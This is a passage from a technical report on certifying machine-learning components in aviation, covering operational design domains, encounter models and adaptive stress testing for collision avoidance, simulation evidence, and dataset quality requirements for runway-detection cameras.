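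Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, give more detailed instructions for finding the parameters. Their framework, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), has five steps:

1. Write the concept of operations, with its scenarios.
2. Write the OD as a table. Each row names a condition, says whether the OD includes or excludes it, and gives its values and units.
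3. Break the system down into functions and mark the ones that machine learning will perform.
4. Build the ODD. Keep the OD conditions that matter to the learned function, convert them into what the model perceives, add the characteristics of the sensors, and look for further conditions in standards, existing datasets and a diagram of the things involved. The ODD table has two extra columns, for the distribution of each parameter and for the sensor it comes from. Experts review the result.
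5. Use the ODD to help choose the model's inputs and architecture.

They applied it to PYCASX, a research system that uses neural networks to advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft. The VCAS network gives vertical advice and the HCAS network gives horizontal advice. The OD has both aircraft anywhere between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but VCAS needs only the difference in height, so the OD has to be translated, much as a flight path is translated into pixels. With each aircraft climbing or descending at up to 5,000 feet per minute and at most 60 seconds to go, the largest difference that matters is 10,000 feet, so the ODD runs from −10,000 to 10,000 feet.

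Werner and colleagues then assessed the result against the EASA objectives they had chosen, and judged eight of the eleven requirements fully met and three partly met. DA-03's requirement for a set of parameters is only partly met because most of the distribution column is empty until the team has collected data. They also counted 16 attributes in their ODD for HCAS, compared with 6 in the one that the EU's MLEAP project had written for the same use case.

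A longer list of conditions is better only if the entries are right. Werner and colleagues set the pilot's reaction time to zero seconds, following earlier research, and assume no GPS error. No flight with a human pilot meets the first condition. Still, including reaction time in the table lets a reviewer see the assumption and challenge it, which would be harder if the table left it out.

A more basic weakness is that the table can't express ranges that depend on each other or conditions that change over time. It can only state the combined range for each parameter. EASA specifically wants the ODD to include dependencies, and omitting them allows errors such as the infeasible take-off at 15,000 feet.

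### Working up from recorded data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead draw the boundary around conditions already recorded. They argue that experts can often state a parameter's range but find it almost impossible to write down how parameters interact, for instance when weather is involved. All four authors also worked on the DLR framework.

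The method treats each recorded condition as a point, with one coordinate per parameter. It works as follows:

1. Sort the records into those inside the intended domain and any that are known to be outside it. Set some of the inside records aside, and remove duplicates from the rest.
2. Put a bell-shaped function on each remaining point. It equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. Its width depends on how close the neighbouring points are, so isolated records have little influence.
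3. Combine the functions into one score between 0 and 1 for any new condition.
4. If a record from outside the domain scores too high, shrink the functions responsible until it no longer does.
5. Use the records set aside to choose a threshold that wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of valid conditions. A new condition is in the ODD if its score reaches the threshold.

The combination in the third step is

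```
score(x) = 1 - (1 - a1(x)) * (1 - a2(x)) * ... * (1 - aN(x))
```

where each *a* is the value of one bell-shaped function at the condition *x*. If two records contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The region can take any shape, so it captures dependencies that Werner and colleagues' table can't. Christensen and colleagues tested this on VCAS by declaring part of the domain forbidden. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points, admitted 55% of test points from the forbidden part. The new method admitted 4.2%, and 0.55% when also given examples of forbidden conditions.

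They also built ODDs for VCAS from 622,110 recorded states and for HCAS from 385,925, and compared them with the known domains on a million test conditions each. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were valid. But at the calibrated threshold it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for VCAS and 46% for HCAS, even though they had set the threshold to exclude at most 10%. That limit applies to conditions that resemble the records, and many of the test conditions came from parts of the domain that the recorded flights had not covered.

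| | Kaakai and colleagues | Werner and colleagues | Christensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the parameters come from | requirements allocated from the system | OD, sensors, standards, existing datasets, experts | a list chosen beforehand |
| Where the ranges come from | requirements, later corrected from tests and service | OD, converted to what the model perceives | recorded conditions |
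| Dependent ranges | yes | no | yes |
| Tried on | a take-off example, as illustration | PYCASX, scored by the researchers | artificial shapes, VCAS and HCAS |

None of these trials used images. Collision avoidance needs only a few numbers, such as speeds and angles, and everyone agrees what they mean. Operating conditions are harder to define for the runway camera because its input is images.

### Haze, clutter and the parameter nobody listed

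The main objection to this approach is that the conditions that matter to a camera, such as haze or clutter around an airport, have no obvious numerical range. Cappi and colleagues concede that a list of conditions for a vision system could be infinite, depending on the level of detail, and EASA accepts that some parameters for computer vision will need to be defined by meaning.

The objection is only partly right for haze and clutter. A parameter can be a set of named values, so a team could grade haze as none, light or dense, and surroundings as open country, suburb or city. It could also measure contrast between the runway and its surroundings. Both methods are crude, because two scenes in the same grade may affect the model quite differently, and a dirty lens also lowers contrast. Excluding bad weather, as the LARD team did at first, doesn't avoid the problem, because someone must still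 decide how much haze counts as bad weather.

A parameter missing from the OD table is more dangerous. Werner and colleagues adopt a rule from the automotive standard ISO 34503, under which any attribute not in the table is assumed to have no effect on the system. They add that the team must validate this assumption, but the team can't do that for a condition nobody has thought of.

Under EASA's objective DA-07, specialists in the constituent and in the system around it check that the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete. They will catch errors like the conflict over visibility in LARD's ranges, and a pilot may well think of glare. They are less likely to identify something only the model responds to. Cappi and colleagues mention the texture of the runway surface, which people can hardly see but a model might use.

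Iteration helps with that, because engineers can examine which parts of an image led to a detection and compare them with the experts' list. They may find a bias to remove, such as the model relying on the mountains behind an airport, or features to add because the model mistakes a motorway for a runway. Kaakai and colleagues expect teams to discover novel conditions during testing, validation of the ODD or service. But teams can discover a condition only if it appears in data that somebody examines, and in service that may happen after the condition has caused harm.

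A team could also list every conceivable parameter, but the number of combinations to cover with images would grow quickly. If engineers divide each of LARD's six parameters into five bands, there are 15,625 combinations, and three more parameters raise that to almost two million.

### Can a domain drawn from data show what the data lack?

Given a list of parameters, Christensen and colleagues' method maps where the records are dense and where there are none, including gaps in unusual combinations of values that checking each parameter's range separately would miss. To know whether a gap matters, engineers also need a separate statement of where the system ought to work, because the map doesn't show whether an empty region is impossible, forbidden or merely unrecorded. Christensen and colleagues could report that their ODD missed 41% of the valid conditions for VCAS only because they already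 knew the true domain.

The method cannot add a parameter that the records lack. If the records have no column for glare, an approach with glare and one without it are the same point, and the glare approach gets a high score. Christensen and colleagues also state that unsafe conditions in the records stay in the ODD, and that valid conditions missing from the records stay out. They offer the result as one piece of evidence alongside expert work.

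Deriving the ODD from the dataset also risks a circular argument, as with the toy height network when its examples served as its specification. An ODD derived from those examples would end near 2,000 feet, and the dataset would cover it almost perfectly. The 2,000-foot limit would be a useful warning not to use the network higher up, but the coverage would be no evidence that the dataset is complete. Werner and colleagues sensibly use existing datasets to discover new attributes but do not generate the ODD from them alone. They also find it unclear whether EASA would accept an ODD based on collected data at all.

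## How are operating scenarios chosen for testing?

An operational domain defines the conditions for a flight. A scenario is a sequence of events within those conditions or at their edge. For example, an aircraft joins the approach, a gust pushes it left, and a minute later the low sun appears beside the runway. Engineers can sample the domain to learn how often a model is wrong on single inputs, but they can't learn this way what happens when the aircraft acts on a wrong output, because each action changes the model's next input.

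TaxiNet is a research neural network for steering an aircraft on the ground. It uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a hand-written controller uses those estimates to steer. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, and each test is 30 seconds of simulated taxiing.

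A test on single images would give the same score to errors of the same size, whether they cancel out over time or push the aircraft steadily to one side. Suppose, to simplify, that each steering update removes a fifth of the estimated offset and that every estimate is wrong by 2 metres. If the errors alternate between left and right, they largely cancel, and an aircraft that starts on the centreline never strays more than 0.4 metres from it. If they all point the same way, the aircraft passes the 1.5-metre limit at the seventh update and ends up 2 metres off.

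Experiments on TaxiNet support this. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) compares the network's errors on single images with failures of the whole system, and concludes that the errors may be a poor guide to the failures. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) agrees, and suggests that the rest of the system can compensate for some errors. Position also matters, as *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found that the steering was particularly unsafe near the edge of the runway.

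### Where scenarios come from

Some scenarios come from hazard analysis, which works backwards from a failure condition. If the condition is "the aircraft lands beside the runway", engineers ask what sequences of events could lead there. Past accidents reveal some of these sequences. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, describes the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, where one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with the advice of TCAS, the collision avoidance system on board. The accident is a reason to test any successor to TCAS in scenarios where a pilot doesn't follow its advice.

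Experts can also write scenarios directly, or take a basic encounter and vary the climb rates, accelerations and miss distances to make it harder. This takes little effort and the scenarios are easy to review, but they only include the difficult combinations that somebody thinks of.

Recorded flights contain combinations of conditions that nobody thought of, but even a large archive contains few near-collisions because they are rare. A recording also doesn't change in response to the system under test. For example, if a runway detector would have steered the aircraft further left, the video doesn't show the view from there.

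A statistical encounter model avoids both problems by learning from recordings how aircraft behave near one another and generating new encounters of the same kind. The generated encounters still have to suit the function under test. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) warns that encounters meant to trigger a collision avoidance manoeuvre may not suit a system designed to keep aircraft well clear of each other.

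### Building encounters from radar tracks

ACAS X is the family of systems that the FAA developed to replace TCAS. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, using a table of costs that its designers computed in advance. It is not a trained network, although researchers have compressed such tables into networks. Its testers still had the same problem as the makers of learned systems, because nobody can tell what a huge numeric table will do by reading it line by line.

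They used encounter models from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*. The laboratory built them in five steps:

1. Collect reports from 130 radars across the United States, join them into tracks, and merge the tracks that several radars made of the same aircraft.
2. Pick out pairs of aircraft close enough for a collision avoidance system to become involved. There were about 1,600 such encounters a day between December 2007 and August 2008. Leave out formation flights, approaches to closely spaced parallel runways and special-use airspace.
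3. Describe each encounter by variables such as altitude layer, class of airspace, airspeed, vertical rate, turn rate and angle of approach, and sort the values into bins.
4. Decide which variables depend directly on which. The resulting diagram is a Bayesian network.
5. For each variable, count how often each value follows each combination of the values it depends on, and divide by the total to get probabilities.

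The fourth step is a compromise between too few links, which would make the model lose real patterns such as the rarity of fast turns combined with fast climbs, and too many, which would leave too little data to estimate all the probabilities. For the model of aircraft flying without help from controllers, a network with no links needed 16 parameters and a fully linked one needed more than 7.6 million. The version that scored best against the radar data needed 9,296.

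For example, suppose that the records for a certain altitude layer and class of airspace contain 1,000 moments of level flight, and that one time step later 970 of the aircraft are still level, 20 are climbing and 10 are descending. The table's row for level flight then holds the probabilities 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. To generate a flight, the program draws a starting situation from one network, then draws a random number at each step to choose what the aircraft does next. Once the aircraft is climbing, the program uses the row for climbing aircraft. The simulated aircraft can therefore level off or turn several times in one encounter, which earlier models did not allow.

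When air traffic controllers are involved, what one aircraft does depends on the other, so the program generates both flights together. ACAS X's testers used this kind of model, called a "correlated" model. When two aircraft are flying visually without a controller, the program generates each flight independently.

The models are limited by their records, which cover American traffic in 2007 and 2008. For new types of aircraft, developers may have to rely on expert knowledge instead, according to the 2025 review.

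### How often does each scenario occur?

Testers run the generated encounters in a simulator, once with the collision avoidance system and once without, and count the near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In simulations, the risk ratio for TCAS is about 1/8 when one aircraft carries the system, and about 1/62 when both do and their pilots follow its advice.

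Results like these depend on the mix of encounters. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) quotes FAA figures comparing ACAS Xa with TCAS on several sets of encounters. On nearly six million encounters from the correlated model, ACAS Xa had about 20% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS. On another 100,000 encounters, difficult enough that TCAS failed in about 4% of them, it had 54% fewer. Neither percentage describes the benefit of ACAS Xa in service unless the encounters match the traffic it will meet there.

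The same issue can decide whether a runway detector passes. Suppose the requirement is at most one failed approach in 10,000, that 1% of approaches are in fog, and that the detector fails on 2% of those and on 0.001% of the rest:

```
fog:    0.01 * 0.02     = 0.0002
rest:   0.99 * 0.00001  = 0.0000099
total:                    0.00021, or 2.1 in 10,000
```

The detector's overall failure rate is twice the target, although its failure rate across 99% of approaches is one-tenth of the target. Fog accounts for 95% of the failures.

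A test set without fog would have shown 0.1 failures in 10,000 approaches, a comfortable pass. A test set that was half fog would have shown about one in 100, which is far too pessimistic. Testers may still want plenty of fog, since that is where the failures are. They can test 10,000 approaches of each kind and then multiply each failure rate by the real frequency of its condition, as in the sum above. Collision avoidance testers use a similar technique, called importance sampling, in which they generate dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and then correct for the difference. If a near mid-air collision happens in one encounter in a billion, plain random sampling would take billions of runs to estimate its rate.

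The correction works only if the frequencies are right. This detector would meet its target if fog affected fewer than about 0.45% of approaches, so an error of half a percentage point in the weather statistics is enough to change whether it passes. The average also hides differences between operators, because an airline based at a foggy airport could have many times the average failure rate with the same approved equipment.

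### Searching for the likeliest failure

Nearly all randomly sampled runs are uneventful flights. Adaptive stress testing (AST) instead searches directly for failures. Almost any system fails if conditions are extreme enough (a pilot can always swerve into another aircraft at the last second), so Lee and colleagues designed AST to look for the *most likely* sequence of events that ends in failure.

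The simulator contains the system under test and everything around it. In the ACAS X experiments, that meant two or three aircraft, their sensors and their pilots. Disturbances are the random events that the search program may choose. Here they were the manoeuvres pilots make when they are not following an advisory, and the encounter model gave the likelihood of each. The program starts from a fixed situation and proceeds as follows:

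1. At each one-second step, choose a disturbance and advance the simulation.
2. Receive the disturbance's likelihood, the distance between the aircraft, and whether a near mid-air collision has occurred.
3. Stop at a collision or after 50 steps, and add up the reward.
4. Use the total to improve the choices in the next run. Repeat, 2,000 times in the two-aircraft experiment.
5. Return the run with the highest reward.

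The reward has three parts:

```
at every step:             + log(likelihood of the disturbance)
at the end, if it failed:  + R
at the end, if it did not: - miss distance
```

The miss distance guides the search towards failures, because a run that brings the aircraft closer together scores better even if they pass safely. All failures receive the same R, so the logarithms determine how they rank. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods. Three events with a probability of 0.1 each score −6.9, while two events with a probability of 0.5 each and one of 0.0001 score −10.6. The first sequence ranks higher because it is 40 times as likely.

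The program chooses each disturbance using Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used to play board games. It keeps a tree of the disturbances it has tried, favours branches with good average rewards, gives a bonus to those it has seldom visited, and occasionally adds a new one. Beyond the end of the tree, it picks disturbances at random until the run ends.

Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read or set. Their search therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing manoeuvres directly. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so replaying them could return the simulation to any earlier point. The search outputs a list of seeds that engineers can replay to watch the failure.

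They tested prototypes of ACAS Xa while the FAA was still developing it. In the last two experiments, they ran both systems side by side and rewarded the search for finding scenarios in which one failed and the other succeeded.

| What the search looked for | Starting situations | Near mid-air collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, two aircraft | 100 | in 18 situations |
| ACAS X fails, three aircraft | 100 | in 25 situations |
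| ACAS X fails, TCAS succeeds | 2,700 | 28 of 27,000 paths, from 10 situations |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X succeeds | 2,700 | 39 of 27,000 paths, from 22 situations |

With the same computing time in the two-aircraft case, plain random sampling found no near mid-air collisions at all.

The 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting situations were likely to lead to trouble and the search chose disturbances to make things worse. The other 82 situations can't be counted as safe either, because Lee and colleagues could not tell whether no failure was possible or the search had missed one.

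The experiments are valuable for the specific failures they found. In several, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, every aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and they all flew the same climb rate, closing on one another without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, which is some evidence that the method finds real weaknesses.

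"Most likely" means most likely according to the simulator. Lee and colleagues considered some of the sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their model predicted, because the model left out the earlier traffic alerts that warn pilots in practice. Underestimating a scenario's likelihood is more worrying. Their simulated pilots always obeyed an advisory once the delay had passed. The search could therefore never have produced the Überlingen collision, in which a crew kept following the controller instead of the advisory, so that scenario has to come from hazard analysis.

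*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applied AST to the software that predicts an aircraft's path, varying winds, airports and waypoints. No aviation experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have followed, though *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies AST to ships. For a runway camera, the hard part would probably be estimating how likely each condition is. Lincoln Laboratory could count manoeuvres in radar data, but there is no comparable record of how often glare appears on wet concrete, or how long it lasts.

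### What can simulated flight be credited with?

A failure found in simulation is easier to use than a million simulated flights without one, because engineers can check that one case against the real equipment. The failure-free flights count as evidence only if the simulator is accurate in all the conditions they cover.

Collision avoidance is the easier case because the system receives only a few numbers, and a simulator can produce realistic values for them. Even so, the ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two flight-test campaigns and used the measurements to correct and validate its simulation tools. According to the 2025 review, such tests are not meant to demonstrate the safety level, because cost and safety limit them to a few encounter geometries. A nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations then showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking software still needed changes.

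If the system uses a camera, the simulator must also render realistic images. A detector may do well on rendered runways because their edges are unusually clean, or badly because the rendered grass differs from any in its training images. *LARD* (2023), the paper that introduced the runway dataset, therefore includes a task in which developers train on synthetic images and test on real footage of the same runways. This measures the gap between synthetic and real images for one detector, and only in the conditions shown in the footage.

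Another approach compares the images themselves. *PASS* (2026), which presents a simulator for precision approaches, describes the usual method: convert real and simulated images into lists of numbers with a fixed set of features, then measure how far apart the two collections are. One such measure, maximum mean discrepancy, can be written as

```
MMD² = average similarity within the real images
     + average similarity within the simulated images
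     - 2 * average similarity between real and simulated
```

If the two collections have the same distribution, the terms cancel, apart from chance differences between samples. If images have a similarity of 0.8 to others in their own collection but only 0.5 to those in the other, the result is 0.6. A small value is reassuring only if the chosen features include those the detector responds to. A more direct check is to film a real approach, simulate it with the same path and lighting, and compare the detector's errors frame by frame, including how long they last.

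Duration also matters if engineers simulate the detector's errors directly instead of using images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models TaxiNet's camera, network, controller and aircraft together as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. This avoids rendering, but if the model draws each error independently of the last, it will produce too few of the long runs of errors in the same direction that took the taxiing aircraft past its limit.

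In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions and how it links to the safety assessment, but does not say how much of it may come from simulation. The case for accepting simulation evidence is strongest for the aircraft's motion and the controller's response, which engineers can compare with ordinary flight-test data. It is weakest for how often the detector fails in rare conditions. A team with few real night or fog images needs the simulator most for those conditions but has the least real data to check it against. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, used a flight simulator partly because their real images included none taken at night.

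## How is a dataset shown to be good enough?

In machine learning, examples partly replace the written requirements and code of a conventional program, so a wrong example can lead to a wrong output in flight. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) compares training data to the binary code of a conventional system. It also describes a dataset as, to some extent, the function's specification written as a list of inputs paired with their correct outputs.

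A runway detector has no fuller specification than its examples, because nobody can describe every way a runway may look. But as the toy height network showed, a team learns nothing by comparing the examples with themselves. It needs separate requirements for the data, called data quality requirements (DQRs), and has to check the data against them.

### From navigation databases to training data

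Aviation already has a standard for data that affect safety, ED-76A, which RTCA publishes as DO-200B. It applies, for example, to the navigation database that a flight management system uses to guide the aircraft. The standard governs how companies process data between origin and use. They define the qualities users need, set procedures to preserve those qualities, and check the results through reviews and audits.

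EASA uses this standard as the starting point for objective DA-04 in Issue 2. Under that objective, the applicant writes DQRs for all data used in training, testing and verification. The table lists the main qualities, with invented examples.

| Quality | Example for a runway camera | In ED-76A/DO-200B? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | the team can trace every image to a flight or a rendering program | yes |
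| Integrity | no image or label has changed in storage or transmission | yes |
| Accuracy and resolution | runway corners are correct to within one metre | yes |
| Format | all distances are in metres | yes |
| Timeliness | runway markings look as they will when the system is in use | yes |
| Completeness | the images cover the whole ODD | yes, for finite lists |
| Annotation | all labellers mark the same four corners | no |
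| Representativeness | each condition is about as common as in operation | no |
| Independence | no test image is a near-copy of a training image | no |

Completeness changes the most between the two uses. A navigation database is complete if it contains, say, every runway and taxiway in France, which someone can check against a list. No such list exists for images of runways, so Picard and colleagues say that a statistical criterion has to replace strict completeness. Accuracy also becomes harder to specify. The precision an airport map needs follows from the precision of the trajectory and from the algorithm that computes it, but in machine learning the algorithm is derived from the data.

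The objectives that follow DA-04 cover how to carry out the requirements. The applicant collects data in line with the ODD and the DQRs (DM-01), divides the data into training, validation and test sets (DM-06), and verifies them throughout (DM-07). EASA expects stricter DQRs at higher assurance levels. At a low level, for instance, it might accept some overlap between the test set and the other two.

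### Requirements first, images second

Picard and colleagues worked out a procedure for this on a railway example, a camera system that reads light signals for the train. They put that function at the highest rail safety level, roughly equivalent to DAL A. The team writes three documents:

1. The Dataset Definition Standard holds general recommendations for any project, about 50 in its first version. One of them is to record data with equipment as close as possible to the equipment that will be in service, and to justify any difference.
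2. The Dataset Requirement Specification turns those recommendations and the system's own requirements into requirements for one dataset. "Works day and night", for example, becomes a range of light levels.
3. The Dataset Verification Plan gives a procedure for checking each requirement. Where possible the procedure is a program, and otherwise it is a set of instructions for inspectors.

The plan has to exist before anyone collects data, because a check may need information that training doesn't. Their example is the height of the sun, which changes the shadows and can cause lens flare. A program calculates it from the time and GPS position of each image, so the team has to record both when it takes the pictures. The program then counts the images in each range of heights, and the dataset fails if any count is more than 10% off the required number.

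Deciding which conditions to specify is harder. Train drivers know that speed and changes in contrast affect how well they see a signal. But a condition that makes no difference to a driver may still matter to a model, and the team may have to write the specification before the model exists. Picard and colleagues therefore suggest following the light from its source to the sensor and asking what could alter the image at each point. On an approach, the light travels from the sun to the runway surface, then through the air and the windscreen to the lens. A team using this method would have to consider how a wet surface reflects a low sun, so it might well have found the glare that was missing from the earlier example. It would also have a long list of conditions and little idea which ones matter.

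They add an unusual requirement, which they call innocuity. The dataset should specify nothing except the intended function, unless the team can show that anything extra does no harm. For example, if every dusk image came from one airport beside a lake, a detector that looked for the lake at dusk would fit those images as well as one that looked for the runway.

### Checking images and labels one at a time

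EASA expects the applicant to write, refine and review the labelling instructions, and to set DQRs for any labelling contractor. The instructions need more detail than one might expect. For example, where the landing threshold lies some way beyond the start of the pavement, one labeller told to "mark the four corners of the runway" may mark the pavement and another the threshold.

Having two people label every image reveals such differences. If each gets 2% of the labels wrong, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 4% of the images, and a third person can settle those. Both will be wrong on only 4 images in 10,000. The check is weaker when their mistakes are not independent, because two people who misread an instruction in the same way will agree on the wrong label.

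Inspectors can save work by auditing a random sample. If they check 300 labels and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the labels are wrong. For manual checks like this, Picard and colleagues want the verification plan to specify the sampling method, the criteria for passing and the skills of the inspectors in advance.

Synthetic images need no human labellers, because a program can project the known positions of the runway corners onto each image. Any errors in the labels then come from errors in those positions. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) started from an open database of the world's runways and found that its corner positions were usually off by a few metres, and sometimes by more where an airport had repainted its markings. In images 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, like those in the paper, a sideways error of 3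 metres shifts the label by less than half a pixel from 6,000 metres away, but by nine or ten pixels from 280 metres.

The same runway can also sit in slightly different places in different image sources, so they corrected the positions separately for each source:

1. Place a virtual camera above each end of the runway, pointing straight down.
2. Look through the pictures and discard runways that are missing or badly drawn.
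3. Use an object detector, trained on 500 hand-labelled pictures, to find the painted stripes near the threshold and so the two corners.
4. Convert the corners from pixels back into latitude and longitude.

One learned model thus supplies the labels for training another. If the detector misplaces a corner, every image of that runway end from that source has the same error. Inspectors should therefore sample runways rather than images, because three hundred images of ten runways would give them little more than ten independent cases.

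Cleaning the data can add errors. Issue 2 mentions filling in missing values, generally with the mean. In a radar track, that could put a descending aircraft at the dataset's average altitude for one second, and the value would look normal. Interpolating between the neighbouring points would be safer. EASA does require the applicant to make sure that the data still meet the DQRs after each transformation, and to be able to reproduce each transformation.

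### Keeping the test set independent

A test score will overstate a model's performance if the test images are nearly the same as the training images, which happens easily with video. An aircraft approaching at 140 knots moves 2.4 metres between frames at 30 frames per second. From 1,500 metres away, that enlarges the runway in the image by less than 0.2%. If a program randomly assigns 80% of the frames to training and 20% to testing, 96% of the test frames will have an immediate neighbour in the training set, so a model that had only memorised its training frames would score well.

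EASA requires that the test set share no data point with the other two sets, but neighbouring frames count as different data points, so nearly identical images can still end up in both the training and test sets. Picard and colleagues, who had the same problem with video from trains, warn against this. The simplest way to avoid it is to assign all the frames from a flight to the same set.

Two flights to the same airport still share the runway, buildings and hills. A detector trained on images from one flight may do well on the other because it has learned what that airport looks like. For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues split the list of airports in half, so no runway in the test set appears in training. The dataset has up to 30 images per runway from each image source. If they had split the images from one source in half at random, the chance that a test image of a runway with 30 images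 showed a runway absent from training would have been about one in 500 million.

Airport location seems to matter a great deal. Lindén, Forsberg and colleagues (2021), in *Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection*, found it the most critical parameter to vary when building a runway detection dataset. However, splitting the data by airport leaves less for training, because the model never learns from half of the airports. Even a large dataset may contain little independent evidence. LARD 2.0 has about 110,000 images but only 260 airports, so for any fault that depends on the airport, the test half amounts to about 130 independent cases.

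### Counting cells

Once the individual images are in order, the team has to ask whether the set as a whole covers the ODD. One method in Issue 2 is to divide each parameter into bands, which turns the ODD into a grid of cells, and to count the data points in each cell. This works well with a few parameters, but ten parameters with five bands each give

```
5^10 = 9,765,625 cells
```

A million images could occupy at most a tenth of them. If they are scattered evenly at random, the expected share of empty cells is

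```
(1 - 1/9,765,625)^1,000,000 = about 0.90
```

Some of the empty cells will be infeasible, and the team can remove those from the count, but doing so won't make a dataset good enough if 90% of its cells are empty.

A less demanding goal is to cover every pair of bands. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, which makes 1,125 combinations in total. Each image covers 45 of them. A few dozen carefully chosen images could be enough, and a million evenly scattered ones would put about 40,000 in each combination.

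This leaves out any problem that takes three conditions together. Suppose glare appears only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the aircraft is flying towards the sun:

| Image | Sun | Runway | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | wet | away from the sun |
| 2 | low | dry | towards the sun |
| 3 | high | wet | towards the sun |

Each pair of the three conditions occurs in one of these images, and none of the images contains glare.

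The team could also cover all 15,000 triples. A million evenly scattered images would almost certainly cover every combination of six bands, even though 90% of the full cells would be empty. The empty cells are therefore less of a concern if failures depend on only a few parameters at a time. Nobody has established that for runway detectors, and real images are never evenly scattered. Flights cluster around the normal approach in ordinary weather, so adding more of them leaves the rare combinations empty.

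Even a full grid is limited evidence that a dataset is good enough. One image in a cell shows that the dataset includes that condition, but hardly shows that the model works in that condition. Two images in the same cell can also differ in some way that affects the model's output, and the grid doesn't cover parameters that nobody listed.

### Why completeness and representativeness pull apart

A dataset is complete if it covers the whole ODD, and representative if conditions appear in it about as often as they do in operation. Improving one can make the other worse. If 1% of real approaches are in fog, a representative dataset of 10,000 images would have 100 images of fog. Dividing these by distance, bank angle and brightness, with five bands each, gives 125 cells. If the images were scattered randomly, about 56 cells would be empty.

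Adding 1,900 more fog images would almost certainly leave no fog cell empty, so the dataset would be more complete. But fog would then make up 17% of the images instead of 1%, so an average score over the dataset would no longer reflect performance in ordinary service.

For training, the enriched set is usually better, since a model learns little about fog from 100 images. For testing, the team can enrich the rare conditions and then weight the results by their real frequencies, as in the fog calculation for the runway detector. Picard and colleagues allow departures from the operational proportions if the team justifies them, for instance because they push the system towards safer behaviour. EASA asks for attention to both properties in each of the three sets, but doesn't say how much of one a team may give up to improve the other.

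For simple quantities such as altitude or image brightness, Issue 2 lists standard statistical tests of representativeness. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the dataset but 45% of real approaches fall below a certain brightness, that gap is at least 0.15. Applicants should choose the test before they see the results, so that they aren't tempted to pick one the data pass. They also need to know the real distribution, which they often don't. Testing parameters one at a time can also miss errors in how often they occur together. For example, a dataset may contain the right proportions of foggy approaches and night approaches but no foggy approaches at night.

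The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard's definition of a representative dataset, as Cappi and colleagues quote it, also has a loophole. The dataset must cover the full range of each parameter and match the *specified* distribution, which may differ from the real one. Bougacha and colleagues drew their aircraft positions uniformly from the permitted ranges, which is good for completeness. If the specification called for a uniform distribution, such a dataset would also count as representative, even though airliners' real positions aren't spread uniformly. The LARD 2.0 program can also draw from a bell-shaped distribution or use recorded flight paths, and either would probably be closer to real traffic.

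### How the LARD team checked its dataset

Cappi and colleagues wrote four DQRs for an aviation dataset and checked the dataset against them, one of the few published checks of this kind. The dataset's catalogue entry, *Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD)*, lists over 17,000 synthetic images and more than 1,800 labelled real ones.

Synthetic images should resemble what a real camera would record. The team chose Google Earth Studio because labelling enough real images would have cost too much and its images looked fairly realistic. They left comparing the synthetic images with real ones to future work, so this requirement remained unverified.

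The dataset should be **complete**, meaning that it covers the operating conditions and scenarios. Cappi and colleagues plotted the aircraft positions in three dimensions and saw that the training positions filled the approach cone and the smaller test set was spread through it. They also mapped the airports, which are all over the world and have surroundings ranging from snow to cities. They judged both the positions and the airports by eye and set no minimum number of images for any part of the cone.

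**Representativeness.** Here the team assumed that the test set faithfully represented the ODD, and compared the training set with it:

- In both sets, runway centres were spread evenly around the middle of the image. The top and bottom were nearly empty, because of the limits on pitch and a watermark that users are expected to crop out.
- In the real images, runways lay somewhat towards the bottom right, apparently because of where the cameras sat in the cockpit.
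- Most runways filled between 20% and 80% of the box drawn around them, and nearly all the boxes were larger than 25 × 25 pixels, which is enough for a person to recognise a runway.
- Few boxes were large. Cappi and colleagues warn that this may bias the model when the aircraft is close to the runway.
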